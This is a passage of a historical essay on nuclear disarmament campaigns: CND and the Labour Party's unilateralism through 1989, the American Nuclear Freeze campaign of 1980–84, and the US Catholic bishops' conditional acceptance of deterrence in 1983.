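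The superpowers' 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests then removed much of the fear that had driven CND's growth. Labour won the 1964 election, and despite all that Wilson had said against an independent deterrent, his government kept the Polaris submarines that the Conservatives had ordered. The last Labour government of the 1970s secretly paid to modernise the missiles. Another victory at the party conference would therefore not have fixed the weakness in CND's plan, which was that Labour ministers could ignore the party.

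### Cruise missiles and the 1983 manifesto

In December 1979 NATO decided to base American cruise missiles in Britain and other European countries, and CND revived almost at once. Joan Ruddock, who chaired it, said in 1983 that it had grown in four years from a few thousand members and supporters to a quarter of a million. In September 1981 marchers, most of them women, reached Greenham Common in Berkshire, where the first missiles were due, and set up a peace camp that soon admitted only women. The government also planned to replace Polaris with Trident, a more powerful American missile. CND opposed this plan as well as the cruise missiles and Britain's existing nuclear weapons.

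Labour MPs elected Foot as leader in 1980, and party conferences again backed unilateralism. In 1981 several senior figures, including Rodgers, left to found the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which fought the next election in an alliance with the Liberals. Many of Rodgers's old campaigners joined him. Other opponents of unilateralism stayed in Labour. In March 1983 The Press's *Former P.M.s lead revolt* (1983) reported that two former Labour prime ministers, Wilson and James Callaghan, and more than twenty other MPs had formed a group to keep unilateralism out of the manifesto.

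The manifesto was a compromise. Labour would cancel Trident and refuse cruise missiles. It would put Polaris into disarmament negotiations, but it also promised to carry out its "non-nuclear defence policy", after consultation, before the next parliament ended. The drafters added that unilateralism and multilateralism must go hand in hand. They left unclear what would happen to Polaris if the negotiations failed. The Soviet Union had no reason to offer anything for Polaris if Labour would give it up anyway, but Labour would not have a non-nuclear policy if it kept the missiles.

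Healey, by now deputy leader, said on 20 May that Labour would keep the submarines unless the Russians cut the forces they aimed at Britain. On 24 May The Guardian asked in an editorial whether Polaris would go or not, and the Conservative Research Department (1983) reprinted the editorial in full for the Conservatives' press briefing. Foot had already told reporters that Labour proposed to include Polaris in the talks, and he now told an audience in Birmingham that voting Labour meant voting for a Britain without nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *British Labour Party revises nuclear disarmament stance to win voters* describes a bitter private argument in which Healey told Foot that he couldn't fully support him unless the party clarified its position, and Healey largely got his way.

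Then, two weeks before polling day, the former prime minister Callaghan attacked his own party's unilateralist defence policy in a speech to his constituents in Cardiff. Militant (1983), the partisan newspaper of a Trotskyist group inside the Labour Party, called the speech a stab in the back and complained that his office had alerted the press two days beforehand.

### How much unilateralism cost Labour

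Labour lost badly on 9 June. Its vote fell by about three million, or more than a quarter, from 11,532,218 in 1979 (HistorySaid, *United Kingdom 1979 Election*) to 8,456,934 (HistorySaid, *United Kingdom 1983 Election*). Election Polling's figure for 1979 is slightly lower, but not by enough to matter. Johnson's claim that some 700,000 more people voted Labour in 1983 than in 1979 is wrong. She may have misread either Labour's lead of 676,000 votes over the alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats or the Conservatives' loss of 686,000 votes since 1979.

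There is good evidence that the nuclear issue hurt Labour. *British defence policy* (1987), an article on how the parties' agreement over defence broke down, cites a poll in which defence ranked second to unemployment among the issues that influenced voters. The Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms. Labour had trailed on defence throughout the 1970s, but never by more than 27 points. Of those who considered deserting Labour, 42 percent gave defence as the main reason, though people who explain their votes to pollsters often repeat whatever has been in the news.

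The voting study *The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* (1986) also finds that Labour's apparent hostility to nuclear weapons cost it a considerable number of votes, even after counting those it gained. The voters it examined generally supported the weapons but worried about who controlled them. The study concludes that Labour could have limited its losses, and perhaps gained votes, by concentrating on Britain's lack of control over American weapons on its soil.

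CND says that clear majorities opposed cruise missiles, Trident and nuclear bases in Britain. People could hold those views and still want to keep Polaris, and many evidently did. This helps to reconcile the polls that each side tends to quote in isolation. Opposing a new American missile or an expensive replacement for Polaris was popular, but giving up the bomb Britain already had was not, and the manifesto combined the two.

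Losing votes is not the same as losing the election, however. Cowling (2017), in *1983 and All That*, collected 51 polls from the campaign. In the first ten, Labour averaged 34 percent and the Conservatives 47, so Labour was already 13 points behind before the public row over Polaris. By the last ten it had dropped to 26. The polls that one company, Marplan, took at intervals show when this happened:

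| Marplan's fieldwork | Conservative | Labour | Liberal–SDP alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | 46 | 34 | 19 |
| 23–25 May | 47.5 | 32.5 | 19 |
| 27 May | 49.5 | 31 | 19 |
| 31 May–1 June | 47 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 June | 44 | 27 | 27.5 |
| 6 June | 47 | 26 | 25 |
| 8 June | 46 | 26 | 26 |

Labour lost three points up to 27 May, when the defence row was at its worst, and another five in the following ten days, as the Alliance gained six. Single polls can easily be a few points out, and some voters may have taken a week to act on what they had heard. Still, the pattern looks more like voters leaving Labour once they saw another way to vote against the Conservatives than like an immediate reaction to its Polaris policy.

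Other explanations have to account mostly for the lead the Conservatives had before the campaign. Margaret Thatcher's government had at first been unpopular for its economic policies, and Vision of Britain's *1983 General Election* (1983) credits victory in the Falklands War of 1982 with greatly improving its fortunes. The Labour left has often preferred this explanation. The economy both hurt and helped the government, with three million people unemployed but inflation at its lowest for fifteen years. Foot was no match for Thatcher in a campaign that, as Ruddock complained, centred on the leaders' personalities. Labour's manifesto, which the Labour frontbencher Gerald Kaufman called "the longest suicide note in history", also promised to leave the European Economic Community, so unilateralism was not its only unpopular policy.

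CND blames Labour's defeat mainly on the SDP, saying that the new party split the opposition and that the Conservatives won with fewer votes than Labour and the SDP had between them. This is true if the Liberals' votes are included, but the combined vote can't be counted as a majority for disarmament. David Owen, the alliance's defence spokesman, said that Labour's defence policies made it unfit to govern. Unilateralism was also one of the reasons the SDP's founders left Labour, along with Europe and the left's changes to the party's rules, so the policy caused part of the damage that CND attributes to the split.

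Unilateralism probably made a bad defeat worse, both directly and by helping to divide the party beforehand. But Labour seems unlikely to have won without it. The policy would have had to account for most of a 13-point gap, when the government had just won a war and its opponents were fighting each other.

Three days after the result, in *Speech by Joan Ruddock at the CND Rally on 12 June 1983*, Ruddock (1983) admitted that CND had made nuclear weapons a major issue and that its opponents had turned this to their advantage. She denied that voters had given the government a mandate for cruise or Trident. She rejected advice that CND pursue more limited aims, because its whole case was that nuclear weapons could not defend Britain, and it would look hypocritical if it stopped saying so. She was willing to prioritise cruise and Trident, but not to drop the larger demand.

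This was honest, and it kept together a movement whose members had joined because they wanted the weapons gone. It also meant not campaigning on the one nuclear question where the election study later found that the public was already uneasy. A campaign for a British veto over American missiles might have won votes, but even if it had succeeded, the missiles would still have been at Greenham Common. Abolitionists had always suspected that arms control would leave the weapons in place and only manage them better.

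### Kinnock's reversal

Labour did not drop the policy at once. Neil Kinnock, who replaced Foot in the autumn of 1983, was a unilateralist, and in 1984 the party conference voted overwhelmingly for his plan for a non-nuclear defence within NATO, despite objections from Callaghan and Healey. In December 1986, Labour promised to scrap Polaris, cancel Trident, close American nuclear bases and spend more on conventional forces instead, as the Los Angeles Times' *Non-Nuclear Policy Won't Hurt NATO, British Laborites Assert* reported. This was much clearer than the 1983 manifesto, and it answered the charge that Labour would leave Britain undefended. Labour lost again in 1987, with about 31 percent of the vote. Johnson says nuclear policy was practically invisible in that election, which is hard to reconcile with the Conservative poster of a surrendering soldier over the words "Labour's policy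 on arms".

The December 1987 treaty that removed the cruise missiles further weakened the case for unilateralism, because the superpowers had negotiated away weapons that British protesters had failed to keep out. In May 1989 Kinnock told the party's executive that he had defended unilateralism to foreign leaders who could not understand why anyone would give up missiles for nothing, and that he would not do it again. The conference accepted the change that autumn. Lewis, a Conservative MP and old opponent of CND, says that Kinnock and Kaufman, by then Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, "tiptoed away" from a policy that had badly damaged the party. Labour now supports keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, and a Morning Star photograph shows Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visiting in March 2025 to lay the keel of the first of the new submarines that will carry them.

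## The Nuclear Freeze campaign in the United States, 1980–1984

Labour had struggled to explain why Britain should give up weapons without getting anything in return. American campaigners avoided this problem by asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time, and for a few years most Americans told pollsters they agreed.

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal, had first worked as a typist at SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that counts warheads. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, she learned there that test ban talks had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would allow only three, and she wondered why the two sides had not settled on five.

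By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told activists in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved.

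### What would have stopped

Under a freeze, neither superpower could test, produce or deploy more nuclear warheads, or more missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* adds that both countries would also stop making plutonium and uranium for weapons. They could repair what they had, and replace an old submarine if the new one carried existing missiles. Forsberg's Call said the superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more. A freeze would have stopped the planned production and left cuts to the existing arsenals for later negotiations.

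Forsberg wanted to stop testing, production and deployment together for practical reasons. If a treaty banned only deployment, a country could stockpile missiles and deploy them when the treaty collapsed. If it allowed testing, engineers could keep making missiles more accurate, and so better suited to a first strike. Freeze supporters also expected that after some years without tests, neither side would trust its missiles enough to attempt a first strike.

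A total ban would also be easier to police, since inspectors who saw any new missile would know that somebody had cheated. The Federation of American Scientists adds in *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) that a militarily useful violation might have to escape notice during testing, production and deployment. A country with an even chance of hiding each activity would have about a 12 percent chance of hiding all three. But Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, judged that satellites could monitor deployment and full missile tests fairly well but that production was hard to monitor. A country that wanted more missiles of a type it had already tested could also skip testing.

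### A first step or the whole journey

The freeze could unite people who disagreed about what should come after it. Abolitionists could support it because arsenals have to stop growing before they can shrink to nothing. People who trusted deterrence but thought 50,000 warheads were enough could support it too. At the campaign's first national conference, in March 1981, some activists regarded the freeze as an end in itself, while Forsberg and others hoped winning it would let them challenge militarism much more widely. They agreed to campaign on the freeze alone. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and the organisers put its headquarters in St. Louis, away from the peace groups of the East Coast.

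The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a conservative attack on the proposal, observed that many of the campaign's leaders clearly wanted total nuclear disarmament but that most of its supporters might not. This difference also worried some abolitionists. In *How Deep a Freeze?*, the veteran peace activist Sidney Lens backed the freeze only as a first step and said campaigners were morally obliged not to conceal their real goal. He feared politicians would turn the campaign into "arms control", noting that most of its sponsors in Congress regularly voted for larger military budgets.

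In *The Nuclear Freeze* (1982), the radical paper *Fifth Estate* refused to sign the petition. It argued that the freeze left deterrence and the people in charge of it untouched, and that activists who thought the public was unready for anything stronger had surrendered before they began. This repeats the legitimation argument, which is less convincing against the freeze than against most treaties. Arms control agreements had usually allowed governments to build certain new weapons, while a real freeze would have allowed none.

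### Why arms controllers were divided

Many arms controllers thought a freeze would take too long to negotiate. They doubted that anyone could define which fighter aircraft counted as nuclear, or that either government would accept the inspections needed to check every factory. They wanted to ratify or update SALT II instead of starting again with a much harder agreement. The superpowers had signed that treaty in June 1979 after most of a decade of talks. It capped each side at 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers, which would have required the Soviet Union to scrap a significant number. President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never came to a vote.

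The peace movement had already tried putting SALT II ahead of a freeze. In 1979 Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed adding a freeze to the treaty. According to Lens, most peace groups supported this larger demand at first but dropped it for fear of endangering ratification, and they got neither the freeze nor ratification.

A more technical objection follows from the silo arithmetic arms controllers had used since the 1960s. A freeze would have stopped the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads, but also the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile of the kind arms controllers preferred. It would have left the Soviet Union's existing ten-warhead missiles in their silos. Critics also pointed out that a freeze on missiles and bombers left each side free to improve its air defences and submarine hunting, which might slowly make retaliatory forces more vulnerable.

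The Federation of American Scientists, which had endorsed the freeze, answered that in practice it would probably be a "negotiator's pause" of about five years, too short for such problems to matter much. This was sensible, but it made the freeze much more like an ordinary arms control agreement, and probably few of the people signing petitions thought they were asking for a five-year pause. That June the Federation also recommended building on SALT II, because this would "save years".

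Yet some of the most experienced arms controllers endorsed the freeze. They included Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author in 1961; Jerome Wiesner, who had introduced the Daedalus issue of 1960; and Paul Warnke, who had negotiated SALT II. Some thought a freeze was in the American interest, including Warnke, who believed the United States was ahead. Others doubted that it was practical but saw it as the best way to push Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, back into negotiations. After years without public backing for any treaty, these arms controllers now had more of it than they knew how to use.

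George Ball, a former under-secretary of state, welcomed the freeze resolution in Congress for another reason. He saw it as a responsible outlet for the public outcry, which he warned might become "more strident" and "less responsible" without serious negotiations. His remarks gave strong evidence to abolitionists who suspected that the establishment wanted to tame their movement.

### How much support it had

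In November 1980, in the campaign's first test, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze. Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House files, notes that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Reagan for president on the same day. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that took up the question backed a freeze. On 12 June, a march and rally in New York was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Macmillan puts the crowd at about 750,000, and Wittner puts it at nearly a million.

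That autumn the freeze was on ballots across the country. Accounts of the results differ mainly because they count different things:

| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowenthal and Freedman, National Academies | State and local ballots in November | Won 25 of 28 |
| Maar | State ballots in November | Won 8 of 9 |
| Wittner | State ballots, including Wisconsin's in September | Won 9 of 10 |
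| Wittner | The District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties | Won all but three local votes |

Arizona was the only state to vote against the freeze. The count of 28 probably leaves out many of the smaller places that Wittner includes. About 18 million people voted on the question, and 60 percent were in favour.

None of these votes bound the federal government. California's Proposition 12, for example, required the governor to write a letter to the president and other officials. Harold Willens, a millionaire who paid for much of the California campaign, had removed a line about spending the savings on social needs because polls suggested that it could lose nearly 10 percent of voters. The proposition won by only 52 to 48, so removing the line may have saved it. But voters in Michigan and New Jersey approved versions that did redirect the money, and Reagan's officials had campaigned especially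 hard in California, his home state.

National polls showed even broader support, though it was conditional. In April 1982 an AP/NBC poll found 74 percent for a verifiable freeze by both sides and 18 percent against, and Wittner's average of five polls from 1983 was 72 percent for and 20 percent against. A New York Times/CBS poll also found 72 percent in favour, but the figures roughly reversed when the question supposed that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

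Reagan said that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, but the United States had more long-range warheads overall, about 9,000 to 7,000 by the Federation's figures. Campaigners who thought both countries could already destroy each other many times over still had to spend their time arguing about who was ahead, because Forsberg's own proposal had given rough equality as the reason to stop now.

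### Through Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, with an identical one in the House. It called on the superpowers to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, and then negotiate reductions. Kennedy often spoke as if this meant an immediate freeze, while his aides assured arms control specialists that it didn't. Reagan endorsed a rival resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, under which both sides would reduce their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. Since the United States could build its new missiles in the meantime, campaigners called this the "phony freeze".

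In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 28 votes to 8, and added a call to approve SALT II if the treaty could still be verified. When the full House debated the resolution on 5 August, opponents proposed a substitute that put reductions first and a freeze later. The substitute won by 204 to 202, and would have failed on a tie if one supporter had switched sides. The House then passed the altered resolution, which was still called a freeze, by 273 to 125.

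The November elections added about 26 votes for the original freeze proposal, and in December Congress refused to pay for the first five MX missiles until the government found a safer way to base them. Alexander Cockburn and James Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this and called it the first time a modern president had lost a vote over a major weapon. However, Congress had only delayed the missile.

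On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, and both supporters and opponents claimed victory. Opponents had spent weeks attaching amendments. Under the final text, American negotiators would aim at "pursuing the objective of negotiating" an immediate freeze, a weaker commitment than a freeze itself. The freeze would cover only weapons that both countries could agree how to verify, and it would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Another amendment protected a vigorous programme of research and improvements to American nuclear forces.

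Within weeks the House and Senate voted to fund the MX. Members could support both the freeze resolution and the missile because the resolution had no legal force, and because even a real freeze would begin only after the Soviet Union had agreed to it. They could argue that until then the United States should keep building, if only to give Moscow a reason to negotiate. This position was consistent, but it also let members please the 72 percent who wanted a freeze without stopping any missiles, much as Labour's 1983 manifesto had tried to please both sides over Polaris.

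In the Senate, several moderates proposed a "build-down", which would require each country to retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. A country with 10,000 warheads that added 1,000 would have to scrap 2,000, leaving it with 9,000. Under a freeze, it would have kept 10,000 until the two sides negotiated reductions. The build-down's effect on the risk of war would depend on whether the new warheads went on single-warhead missiles or on the multiple-warhead MX. Reagan adopted a version of the idea in his negotiating position.

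On 31 October 1983, two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's amendment proposing the freeze. The freeze's supporters had expected to lose and mainly wanted to put senators on record before the election year. The Senate then voted 84 to 13 to keep the build-down under consideration, but only after its sponsors had promised to withdraw it, so it never came to a direct vote.

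Earlier that month the Soviet Union had formally proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations, where 84 countries later voted for it and 19 against. American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda. It may have been, since the Soviet government could make the offer knowing that Reagan would refuse, just as both governments had once safely endorsed complete disarmament.

### Asking for something binding

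In December 1983 the campaign decided to ask Congress to suspend funding for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. The suspension would have taken effect without Reagan negotiating anything first. But members of Congress could not vote for both the suspension and the MX missile, and according to the National Academies, the campaign's support in Congress shrank as a result.

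The new demand was closer to what the activists had wanted from the start. Its failure suggests that many in the 1983 majority would not have backed the resolution if it had changed anything. If so, the votes the campaign lost had meant little. But it also lost the appearance of momentum. The Democrats' 1984 platform called for a temporary halt to testing and deploying several new weapons, as a step towards a full freeze. Their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it but never made it central to the election, and Reagan won easily.

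The campaign's leaders had designed it to avoid frightening anyone, and this attracted members of Congress who would withdraw their support as soon as it became politically risky. Macmillan also blames the lack of a militant wing, which might have made the moderates harder to ignore. That is possible, but CND had a militant wing in 1961 and was no more successful with the British government.

### Whether it changed Reagan's course

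Wittner thinks the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. In April 1982, a month after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, listened to Western disarmament groups. In Wittner's account, pressure from the movement and from Gorbachev left Reagan and his successor little choice but to negotiate.

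The White House took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies took part in a "huge effort" to defeat it. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. Maar found a memo in which an aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration had to adopt the word "freeze" to win over any significant part of the movement. The physicist Edward Teller recommended research on missile defence to Reagan partly as an effective reply to the freeze. In March 1983, while the House was debating the resolution, Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield, which allowed him to promise to make nuclear weapons useless without giving any up.

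Other historians are more sceptical of the campaign's influence. Maar, who mostly agrees with Wittner, lists books by J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson that dispute it, and others, such as Paul Lettow's, that attribute Reagan's change of course to his own wish to abolish nuclear weapons.

The timing partly supports each side. Reagan softened his language within weeks of the freeze reaching Congress, and in May 1982 he promised to respect the SALT II limits and announced talks on reducing long-range weapons. Public pressure very likely contributed to this. But he had already proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, when the protests that mattered were in Europe. Fear of the movement would also have led him to offer more in 1983 than in 1986, yet his most serious bargaining came after 1985, when the American campaign was fading and he had no more elections to face.

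Reagan's remark to Shultz is Wittner's best evidence, because in it Reagan himself connected public concern about arms control with the idea of abolition, but it doesn't show where he got the idea. The campaign probably changed what Reagan said and helped start negotiations that he might otherwise have delayed. Gorbachev did much more than the campaign to bring about the later agreements. Neither superpower ever agreed to the freeze.

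### The appeal of 2025

On 12 June 2025, the anniversary of the New York rally, a group of organisations revived the demand for a freeze in the Arms Control Association's *A New Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025). They asked the United States and the other nuclear-armed states for a mutual, verifiable halt to the development and deployment of more nuclear weapons, and for negotiated reductions as steps towards eliminating them. They also quoted Reagan's sentence about nuclear war, which the disarmament movement had by then adopted too.

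The new appeal is more open about abolition than many of the 1982 petitions were, but it has to persuade nine governments instead of two, and their arsenals are far from equal. The United States had proposed a freeze on long-range weapons in 1964, when its own build-up was nearly complete and the Soviet one had barely begun. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have kept it behind, and Reagan later gave much the same reason for refusing Forsberg's version. China could now make this objection with better justification than Reagan had, because its arsenal, though growing, is still only about an eighth the size of America's.

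## The Catholic bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence, 1983

On 3 May 1983, the day before the House of Representatives passed its freeze resolution, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States voted 238 to 9 for *The Challenge of Peace*, a long pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. Freeze campaigners had mostly avoided asking whether deterrence itself was wrong, since their supporters disagreed about it. The bishops addressed the question directly. They tried to tolerate deterrence as a dangerous practice without approving of it, and concluded that a country could keep a nuclear deterrent for a time, on conditions.

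The bishops had started work in November 1980, after Ronald Reagan's campaign speeches alarmed many of them. They also wanted to be consistent with their opposition to abortion. Archbishop Joseph Bernardin of Chicago, who chaired the drafting committee, said in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* that anyone who opposed abortion as the unjust taking of life could not be indifferent to nuclear war. His committee of five bishops included Thomas Gumbleton, who led the American branch of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, and John O'Connor, a former chief of chaplains in the US Navy.

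### From killing civilians to threatening to kill them

The argument starts from the Catholic doctrine of just war, which allows some defensive wars but limits how anyone may fight them. The principle of discrimination forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and the principle of proportionality forbids even an attack on a military target if the harm far outweighs the good. The bishops held that even if the Soviet Union had already destroyed American cities, it would be wrong to destroy Soviet cities in revenge, and no Christian could rightly carry out an order to do so.

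The bishops also rejected any first use of nuclear weapons, however small, because they thought it very unlikely that anyone could keep the war limited. They were less definite about a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether commanders could still pick their targets amid the destruction, and whether millions would die even in a limited war. They said that people who believed in limited nuclear war had to prove it was possible. They plainly doubted that anyone could, but they stopped just short of forbidding every use.

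This left the problem of deterrence. In 1976 the bishops had declared that it was wrong even to threaten civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence. James Hickey, the archbishop of Washington, quoted this in a June 1982 letter to his archdiocese and asked: "Can we make a threat that we could not legitimately carry out?" (A White House official kept a copy, which is now in the Reagan Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983* (2021).)

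That same month, Pope John Paul II wrote in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982), which his secretary of state read out at the United Nations, that in current conditions deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable". It had to rest on a balance of forces and be a step towards progressive disarmament, and nobody should be satisfied with it, because it could always fail. The Jesuit scholar Winters (1984) points out in *After Tension, Detente* that the pope did not say whether a government could sincerely intend to use its weapons or only threaten to, and did not even specify that he meant nuclear deterrence. Winters doubts that the vagueness was accidental.

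In January 1983 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to Bernardin that the United States did not target "the Soviet civilian population as such". The bishops accepted that this policy, as stated, met the principle of discrimination. But they had learned that the American war plan listed 60 military targets within Moscow, and 60 warheads would destroy the city whatever the planners intended. Officials also admitted to them that a large exchange of strikes on military targets would kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. The bishops called it perverted to excuse a million deaths on the ground that the victims lived near a target.

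Arms controllers held, paradoxically, that weapons aimed at cities were the stabilising kind. The bishops ruled out aiming at cities as murder, but they also opposed weapons that threatened the other side's retaliatory forces, because these made war more likely. That left mainly armies, bases and arms factories, many of them in or near towns. The bishops never described an acceptable target list, and it is hard to imagine one that would both deter an attacker and satisfy their rule of proportionality.

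### The conditions

The bishops called their position a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" of deterrence and set three conditions. Nuclear weapons could serve only to prevent others from using theirs, so plans to fight a long nuclear war or to "prevail" in one were unacceptable. A country could have enough weapons to deter, but could not seek superiority. And deterrence had to be a step towards disarmament, so people should judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

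On these grounds the bishops opposed weapons that were vulnerable to attack but able to destroy the other side's missiles quickly, since these seemed useful mainly for striking first. They added in a footnote that several experts would include the MX and the Pershing II, a medium-range missile bound for West Germany, among these. They also opposed anything that blurred the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. They wanted a comprehensive test ban, deep cuts in both sides' arsenals, and the removal of short-range nuclear weapons from places where an advancing army might overrun them and force a hurried decision to fire. They urged NATO to move quickly towards a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while building up other defences.

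Most of this is ordinary arms control, and Thomas Schelling could have agreed with much of it. But he expected a stable balance to last indefinitely, whereas the bishops would accept one only if it was being phased out.

### "Halt", "curb" and "halt" again

The letter went through three drafts in under a year, and people outside the American church tried to change each of them. The committee finished the first in June 1982. The National Security Council's *Letter to Clare Boothe Luce Commenting on Draft Pastoral Letter* (1982) records that by late July White House staff had written comments for Clark to send to Luce, a prominent Catholic and former ambassador. The Vatican's justice and peace commission and the German and French bishops also sent criticisms that summer and autumn.

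The second draft, in October, was harsher. It described the deterrent relationship as a sinful situation and called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new strategic weapons. Clark replied in an open letter that the draft ignored American proposals for steep reductions. According to Time, officials feared that the bishops would strengthen demands for unilateral disarmament and so weaken the United States in negotiations.

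In January 1983, American and European bishops met at the Vatican. The Press' *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983) quotes a Vatican official who placed the English and Scottish bishops closer to the Americans, and the French and West Germans nearer the middle. A war would probably have started in West Germany. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* complained that by rejecting first use, the American bishops were adopting an old Soviet demand meant to weaken West Germany's faith in American protection. The American bishops still opposed first use, but conceded that NATO would need time to prepare other defences.

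The pope also asked the committee to separate binding church teaching from its practical application. This change mattered more than any single phrase about weapons. Catholics had to accept that nobody may deliberately kill civilians, but they could, after serious thought, disagree with the bishops about first use of nuclear weapons or the MX missile.

In the third draft, in April, the committee replaced "halt" with "curb". The administration could accept a curb because it could build the MX and then agree to limits, but a halt would have stopped the missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *US welcomes a change in bishops' A-arms letter* reported that the State Department praised the new draft for its better understanding of American strategy. A month later in Chicago, the full conference restored "halt". In a footnote, the bishops explained that they had chosen their own wording so that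 nobody could identify them with one political initiative, evidently the Freeze.

Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms* credits Reagan's officials with two revisions to the final text, one acknowledging their interest in arms control and the other their opposition to targeting civilians. These were small gains for nearly a year of lobbying, but the bishops also dropped the phrase "sinful situation." They wrote instead that the relationship between the superpowers should not exist and that they understood how it had come about.

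### Objections from both sides

Many Catholic pacifists thought the letter endorsed the nuclear arsenals. Raymond Hunthausen, the archbishop of Seattle, had called the Trident submarine based near his city "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound" and was withholding half his income tax in protest. His comparison is hard to reconcile with accepting the weapons on condition that their owners plan to give them up. In the letter, the bishops reported the pacifists' main arguments, that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament and that governments might use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons. The bishops said that those who made this legitimation argument were right to be concerned.

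The bishops gave a weaker reason for not condemning deterrence outright. Critics had urged them to condemn it because any use of nuclear weapons, even an accidental one, could grow into a catastrophe. The bishops answered that this required highly technical judgements about hypothetical events. But they had made the same kind of judgement a few pages earlier, when they rejected first use because a small nuclear war would probably become a large one. They could have argued instead that wrongly giving up deterrence would be more dangerous than wrongly giving up first use. A country that gives up first use still has its deterrent, but one that gives up deterrence unilaterally may not be able to recover if its enemy takes advantage. That argument is reasonable, but it is about consequences, and the bishops had insisted that good ends never justify immoral means.

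Defenders of deterrence had the opposite complaint. William O'Brien, a political scientist at Georgetown University, pointed out that deterrence cannot work if the other side is certain that nobody will ever use the weapons. The French bishops addressed this problem directly in November 1983. French missiles were too few and too crude for anything except destroying cities, which the bishops agreed would be a crime. Yet "threat is not use", they wrote, and a country that had to either surrender or threaten could choose the threat as the lesser evil.

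Winters shows why this doesn't work in Catholic terms. If the threat is sincere, the government already intends mass murder, and the church has always taught that the sin lies in the intention as well as the act. If the threat is a bluff and officials know it, the Soviet Union will probably find out. If only the president and prime minister know, the church is telling every officer below them to prepare in good conscience to destroy cities. The Dutch bishops avoided this problem by allowing possession of existing weapons for now, while condemning all use and approving no threats.

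The American position was closer to the Dutch one, and it can be defended against O'Brien's objection. An attacker doesn't need to be sure of retaliation to be deterred. If retaliation would do him a hundred times more harm than the good he hoped to gain, even a 2 percent chance of it makes the attack not worth the risk. Soviet leaders could hardly be 98 percent sure that an American president whose cities were burning would follow the advice of Catholic bishops. The weapons would therefore still deter, but mainly because the president might do what the bishops had forbidden.

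Others thought the bishops asked too much. Philip Hannan, the archbishop of New Orleans and a paratroop chaplain in the Second World War, objected that by their reasoning the Allies would never have attacked German cities. The bishops could have replied that the Allies should not have bombed them indiscriminately. A rival letter by Catholic clergy and laypeople, published in Crisis Magazine's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age Part II*, defended deterrence only as safer than the alternatives.

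### Who was to judge

The bishops called for "continual public scrutiny" of the government's policy and offered to take part. They set no deadline for progress on disarmament, and they didn't say how much progress would be enough, who would judge it, or what Catholics should do if the government failed. Within weeks, Congress funded the MX missile. In September, fourteen of the nearly three hundred bishops issued a statement against the missile.

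In 1985 the conference began to examine whether its conditions were being met, and it approved the results on 25 June 1988. The evidence was mixed. The superpowers had agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, including the Pershing II, but the United States had put the MX into service and was working on a missile shield. The bishops renewed their conditional acceptance and advised against deploying the shield. In *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, a hostile account, Bullert (1989) called this moral disarmament. In 1993, with the Soviet Union gone, the bishops wrote that eliminating nuclear weapons should be a goal of policy as well as a moral ideal, but they kept their conditional acceptance of deterrence.

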